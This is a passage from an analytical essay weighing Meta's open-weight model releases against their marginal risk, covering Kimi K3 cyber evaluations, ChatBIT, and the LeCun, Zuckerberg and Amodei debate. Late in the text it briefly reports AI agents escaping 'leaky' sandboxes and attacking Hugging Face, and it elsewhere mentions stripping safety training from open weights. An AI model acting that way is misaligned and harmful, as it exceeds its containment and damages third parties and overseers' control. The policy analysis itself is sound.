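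Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well as the change. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2022, would show all ten points. But it would be odd to judge the fifth developer by that total, since it can prevent only two of those points by withholding its model. The moving baseline is right for estimating the effect of one company's decision, and the fixed one for deciding whether the industry as a whole is heading toward a dangerous level of risk. Each Meta release can add little risk by the moving baseline while the total measured from the fixed one keeps rising.

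Developers compare their models with each other's releases. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 and two other Chinese models, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Meta then used gpt-oss as part of the baseline for its programming model, Code World Model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that releasing the model was unlikely to add catastrophic biological or chemical risk, because it did no better than gpt-oss, Meta's own earlier release Llama 4 Maverick, and a Chinese model.

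That argument holds if the new model is no better than the old ones, because the risk then stays the same. It is weaker when the new model is slightly better, as with the three to five point improvement that OpenAI measured over DeepSeek R1. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a new model with existing ones, and that a comparison on release day can't establish how much harm will follow once other people start modifying the model.

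### After Kimi K3

The baseline rose again in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and then published its weights. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the model as well behind the leading American models but ahead of other open-weight ones. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choosing on any of 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the strongest comparison models succeeded on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

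Meta can fairly argue that Kimi K3 would still be available if Meta had withheld Muse Spark Open. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable *US* open-weight model, so a Chinese model could be better. If Kimi K3 is at least as good at whatever an attacker needs, releasing Muse Spark Open adds little risk.

But that condition needs evidence for each kind of attack. The two institutes tested hacking, and a model's rank in hacking is little evidence of its ability in biology. Test scores also leave out things that matter to an attacker, such as how easily a model can be retrained and how often it makes things up. Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers, and an attacker who would otherwise have to rent a server to run a larger model might value the privacy of using their own machines more than a few extra points on a test.

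The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from November 2026, describes a more direct comparison. Beam's developers tested whether it gave novices more help than Kimi K3 did in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and used the result as one input in assessing Beam's biological risk. The trial was small and covered only one virus, and its result was not statistically significant. This is the right kind of test for a release that follows Kimi K3, but a trial this small can't rule out much. The comparison also can't show whether Kimi K3 itself was safe to release.

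### Few precedents, or too little time

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Zuckerberg called for humility about biological risk because there are few precedents to suggest how likely an attack is. He wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades, but that this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He wants governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and to speed up the development of treatments. If harmful examples begin to appear, he wrote, "we should adjust our strategy".

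Amodei had taken the opposing view a couple of weeks earlier, in his Anthropic statement on an industry letter supporting open weights. He worries that capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials. He says defending against them would take years even in the best case, and cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid vaccines, as an example.

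Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree partly about whether the materials needed for an attack are scarce enough to control. If they are, Zuckerberg's proposal is a good one, and it would also help against attackers who use closed models or no AI at all. If Amodei is right that the materials are widely available, the proposal would help much less.

The weaker part of Zuckerberg's position is the plan to adjust after harm appears. Meta could stop publishing new weights, but attackers would still have the old ones. The lack of precedents gives him little support, because nearly all the history he cites comes from before people could consult expert-level AI. It does count against treating an attack as likely, since motive and practical skill have evidently been scarce. Amodei's scenario is also still unproven, but waiting for an example is a poor way to learn about the danger because the first one could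 be a pandemic.

### Llama and the Chinese military

One documented military project was built on Llama, though it had nothing to do with biology. Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (November 2024) that six researchers had adapted an early 13-billion-weight version into a tool called ChatBIT. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese military's main research academy. The researchers trained ChatBIT on about 100,000 military dialogue records and intended it for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta replied that its rules prohibited any such use, and argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant given China's own spending on AI.

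The first half of Meta's reply concedes the critics' point about control. Its licence forbade military use, the researchers ignored it, and Meta could neither detect the work nor stop it. The second half is a fairly strong marginal-risk argument. Reuters could not establish how capable ChatBIT was, and a published research paper is not evidence that soldiers used it. China could have built something similar without Llama. Just Security, in an opinion piece critical of Chinese AI, notes that the country's military has adopted Chinese models. Llama may have saved the ChatBIT researchers some time and money, but withholding it would hardly have stopped a state with its own AI industry. A small group would have had fewer substitutes, at least until models like Kimi K3 became free to download.

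## Does openness make AI safer, as LeCun and Meta argue?

A release that helps some attackers could still make people safer if it prevents more harm than it causes. LeCun argued this before the US Senate's intelligence committee on 19 September 2023, two months after Meta released Llama 2, and Zuckerberg has argued it several times since. They say openness reduces several dangers, from hidden flaws in the models to a few companies controlling everyone's information, but it helps with some of these much more than others.

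### Outside scrutiny

*Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) compared open models to open-source software such as Linux, which runs much of the internet. Anyone can read its code, so many people look for flaws and help repair them. LeCun expected the same to happen with AI models.

In the committee's record of the hearing, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), LeCun describes how this worked for Llama 2. Meta's testers spent thousands of hours on the model, hackers attacked it at the DEF CON security conference, and Meta offered bounties to people who reported weaknesses. LeCun said that feedback had been coming in "absolutely all the time" since the release.

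Meta (2024) made the same case to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that was preparing a report on open weights. Meta argued that closed developers rely on their own experts, so flaws can go unnoticed for longer.

Outsiders clearly do find flaws. BadLlama and TamperBench could show how weak the safety training was because the weights were available. Even Mark Warner, the committee's chairman and a sceptic about Meta, said the quick failure of ChatGPT's guardrails was in a sense an argument for openness, since more people would test an open model.

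Fixing the flaws that outside testers find works less well for open models than for open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in Linux, its developers publish a patch, and users have good reason to install it because the flaw endangers their own computers. But a model that will help with a cyberattack endangers other people, so someone planning an attack will keep the old version or strip the safety training from the new one. Outside testing can therefore improve the next model and protect honest users of the current one, but it does little to stop the people the critics worry about.

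Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun, suggested that outsiders could do some of this scrutiny without the weights being released. He agreed that open source suited basic infrastructure but was "less convinced" that it was the best way to reduce harm from powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's approach, in which researchers can experiment with a model through the company's servers, under rules the company sets. He also mentioned a proposal for developers to let outsiders study versions of a model saved at earlier stages of training.

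Under Ding's approach, the developer chooses who gets access and can turn away researchers likely to embarrass it. Tests that involve altering the weights also need more access than a chat service gives. These are reasons to give researchers the weights, but not to release them to everyone.

Meta also told NTIA that closed models create an "illusion of security", because their weights can leak or be stolen. The leak of the first LLaMA shows that the risk is real. But this is mostly a reason to guard weights better, since publishing them makes the loss of control certain.

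### Keeping AI out of a few hands

LeCun told the senators that everyone would eventually interact with the digital world through AI assistants, which would become the repository of all human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he said. He argued that no single company could represent all the world's languages and cultures, and that many people would have to contribute, as they do to Wikipedia.

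LeCun repeated the argument in 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. According to French Tech Journal, he compared AI models to newspapers, each with its own bias, and said that democracy would be in "big trouble" without a variety of assistants built on an open model. He is promoting Project Tapestry, an effort to train such a model by federated learning, in which participants help train it without handing over their data.

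Zuckerberg makes a broader version of the argument in his August 2026 essay for Meta. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He thinks the most dangerous outcome would be leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves.

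This seems to be the best argument for openness, and Amodei accepts much of it. In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he agrees that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. For example, a hospital with its own copy of a model can keep using it even if the supplier raises prices or goes out of business.

But the argument is about a different danger from the one the critics raise. Someone can believe both that open weights limit OpenAI's power and that they make a biological attack more likely, and would then have to weigh the benefit against the risk.

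Publishing weights also spreads power less than Zuckerberg suggests. He warns that an AI able to improve itself could become more powerful than everyone else combined, even with only a fraction of the world's computing power. To prevent this, he wants Meta and other companies to build enough computing capacity to keep most AI working on people's own goals. A person with Muse Spark Open and two desktop computers would have very little influence on the outcome.

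Most of Zuckerberg's plan doesn't depend on open weights. He wants Meta to offer billions of people a personal AI agent, free or at a low price, with a private mode in which even Meta couldn't see their information. That would give many people access to advanced AI, but Meta would still decide which model they got.

### Defenders with more computing power

At the hearing, LeCun said there were "considerably more good people" than bad ones, that the good people were better educated and had more resources, and that AI was the countermeasure against AI attacks. As an example, he said AI had greatly improved the removal of terrorist propaganda and other harmful content from social networks.

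The example supports LeCun's argument less than it seems to. Facebook can remove propaganda because it runs the service where people post it, but Meta has no such control over how someone uses a downloaded copy of Llama. LeCun's email example at VivaTech has the same weakness. He said that email had brought spam and scams and that "we fixed those too", but the companies that run mail services do much of the filtering, and plenty of scams still get through.

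Zuckerberg's 2026 version of the argument is more precise. He expects defenders to have the same models as attackers, or in some cases better ones, and to get more work out of them because they have more computing power. He argues that if everyone had a superintelligent security expert, its widespread use would harden every system. As evidence, he says companies dealing with recent security incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face, had used open models to patch vulnerabilities.

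An invented example shows why extra computing power may not be enough for defenders. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The defenders find and fix 95, while an attacker with a much smaller budget finds 20. If both sides find flaws at random, there is about a 68% chance that the attacker has found at least one of the five the defenders missed, and one may be enough for a successful attack. But if both sides tend to find the easiest flaws first, the defenders will probably have fixed all 20 that the attacker found.

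Whether openness favours defenders in cybersecurity therefore depends on things researchers can measure, such as how much attackers' and defenders' discoveries overlap and how quickly people install fixes. Amodei rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and wants rigorous tests before release to settle the question. His main example is biology, where defences such as vaccines take much longer to produce than software patches.

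Zuckerberg partly concedes the point about timing. He proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models, along with engineers, so that it can start securing critical systems before the public gets access. The proposal is sensible and would work for both open and closed models. But it implies that defenders need a head start, and that giving everyone the same model on the same day might not be safe.

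The best American models are better at hacking than Kimi K3, which gives Zuckerberg some support. For now, defenders with access to those models have better tools than an attacker with Kimi K3. However, defenders have that advantage because the developers of the strongest models have not published the weights.

### The printing press

At VivaTech, LeCun compared people who want to restrict language models to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire, which he said tried to resist the printing press. He argued that language models spread knowledge but do not create it, and he called anyone who would block them as dangerous a "medieval obscurantist". He also considers it arrogant to think that only a few people can be trusted to control AI.

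The comparison with the printing press is a useful warning to regulators, who could underestimate AI's benefits just as the authorities who feared the press underestimated its benefits while pointing to real harms. But it is a poor guide to any particular release, because a language model, unlike a book, can answer a reader's questions and work out why an experiment failed. Language models can also produce new knowledge, and by 2026 they had produced new mathematical proofs. Zuckerberg himself expects invention to be AI's greatest contribution.

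LeCun's comparison also fits a ban on language models much better than it fits Amodei's proposal to test the most capable ones. Even countries with a free press keep some weapons designs secret.

Encryption may be a closer precedent. Meta told NTIA that the United States had once restricted exports of the encryption in early web browsers, then rolled back many such limits after they proved counterproductive. Officials had also feared what enemies would do with that widely useful technology. But encryption mostly protects its users, while a capable model can also help them attack others.

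LeCun's confidence rests partly on his low opinion of the technology. In 2023 he told senators that language models could neither plan nor reason, and that human-level AI might be a decade or two away. *I think he's completely deluded* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he said he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents of AI agents misbehaving, including a July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He blamed the "leaky" sandboxes, the closed-off environments that should have contained the agents. If he is right, safety depends on competent operators, which is awkward for his case for openness because anyone can operate an open-weight model.

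### Who benefits from each position

LeCun said at VivaTech that companies like Anthropic are "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain if free competitors disappeared. Capacity's *Don't listen to CEOs* reports another 2026 interview, about forecasts of job losses, in which LeCun advised people not to listen to chief executives because they have a vested interest in talking up the power of what they sell.

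LeCun has not settled on an explanation of Amodei's motives. While still at Meta, he suggested that Amodei was either dishonest or suffering from a "huge superiority complex", as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. In October 2026 he called Amodei "completely deluded". If Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings, which is hard to reconcile with inventing them for profit.

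In a July 2026 statement, Amodei denies that Anthropic has ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and calls such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He speaks favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

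LeCun's charge seems wrong as he put it, but a more careful version has some merit. Suppose a law bars a model with dangerous knowledge from the market unless its safeguards can withstand a determined attacker. A closed model might pass, while an open-weight model with the same knowledge would probably fail. The law would apply the same test to both and still keep the most capable open models off the market. That might be the right outcome if the danger is real, but it would also benefit Anthropic.

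Meta has a commercial interest in this debate. In his July 2024 letter defending open source, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so giving them away would not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a rival's platform, as Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. Meta told NTIA that a developer might have business reasons not to publish a model at first, "or even at all", given the cost of training. By 2026, Zuckerberg had written that even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable", and Meta was keeping its strongest model closed.

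The two companies' views on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, also reflect their interests. Anthropic has leading models that others want to copy, and Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which he says has helped Chinese developers come within months of the leading American models. Meta has spent much of this period trying to catch up, and Zuckerberg wants the law to protect the freedom to learn "from anything you can observe".

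This is a reason to give more weight to tests that outsiders can check than to either company's assurances, though it doesn't settle who is right.

### How Meta qualified its view

LeCun never argued for releasing everything. His written testimony acknowledged that not every model "can or should be open sourced". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether he wanted the law to require openness, LeCun said it should "certainly not be mandated" and that he was arguing for opening the basic technology, not the products built on it.

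He was less candid about the first LLaMA. He told the committee that Meta had vetted the people who could download it, as a way of testing what it could be used for, but he did not mention the leak.

Meta gave NTIA some examples of restraint. It had published only a demonstration and a paper for Audiobox, an audio model, and had given access only to a small group of researchers because people might use the model to imitate voices. It had also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. Meta said it might be right to let researchers get access first to some highly advanced models.

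Zuckerberg was more confident in his 2024 letter. He argued that open-source AI should be safer than the alternatives because more people can scrutinise it, and that large institutions running it at scale could keep smaller bad actors in check.

In February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which set limits on release for cyber, chemical and biological risks. Meta said it would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic attack unless it could first reduce the risk. It would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" such an attack if it could not reduce the danger. These limits were a real commitment, at least on paper, but the word "uniquely" brings back the problem of the moving baseline, because each time somebody else releases a similar model, there is less that Meta's model uniquely enables.

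That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In the 2026 essay, he writes that it is in nobody's interest for him to be the sole decision-maker, and that Meta's independent directors will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them.

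This is better than leaving the decision to one man, but the essay does not say what the criteria are. Zuckerberg also remains Meta's controlling shareholder, so the directors may struggle to block a release he wants. Public criteria, with outside testers reporting on each model, would be easier to trust.

### The policy dispute in Washington

NTIA's July 2024 report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at the time or to conclude that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence, monitor the risks and be ready to act. This was largely a victory for Meta, which had argued that restrictions would leave a gap for other countries to fill.

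Chinese developers filled much of that gap anyway. At the 2023 hearing, Warner worried that American releases would help foreign governments and their militaries. By 2026, the concern in Washington was American companies' use of Chinese models. In April, the chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation into the security risks, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026).

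In July, after reports that officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. According to Amodei, the companies claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He agreed with much of the rest of the letter but disagreed with both claims as general rules.

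Zuckerberg and Amodei are closer on policy than they sound. Both oppose restricting the use of foreign open models and support limits on chip exports to China. They disagree mainly about testing. Zuckerberg prefers close cooperation between labs and government to a fixed review process, and warns that the United States could lose its lead if American releases are delayed by even a month. Amodei wants tests to be compulsory. Amodei has the better argument when weights are released, because the developer can't recall them if a fault turns up a month later.

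In their November report, the House chairmen recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). Several bills in Congress would go further on testing, and one, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. None had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).
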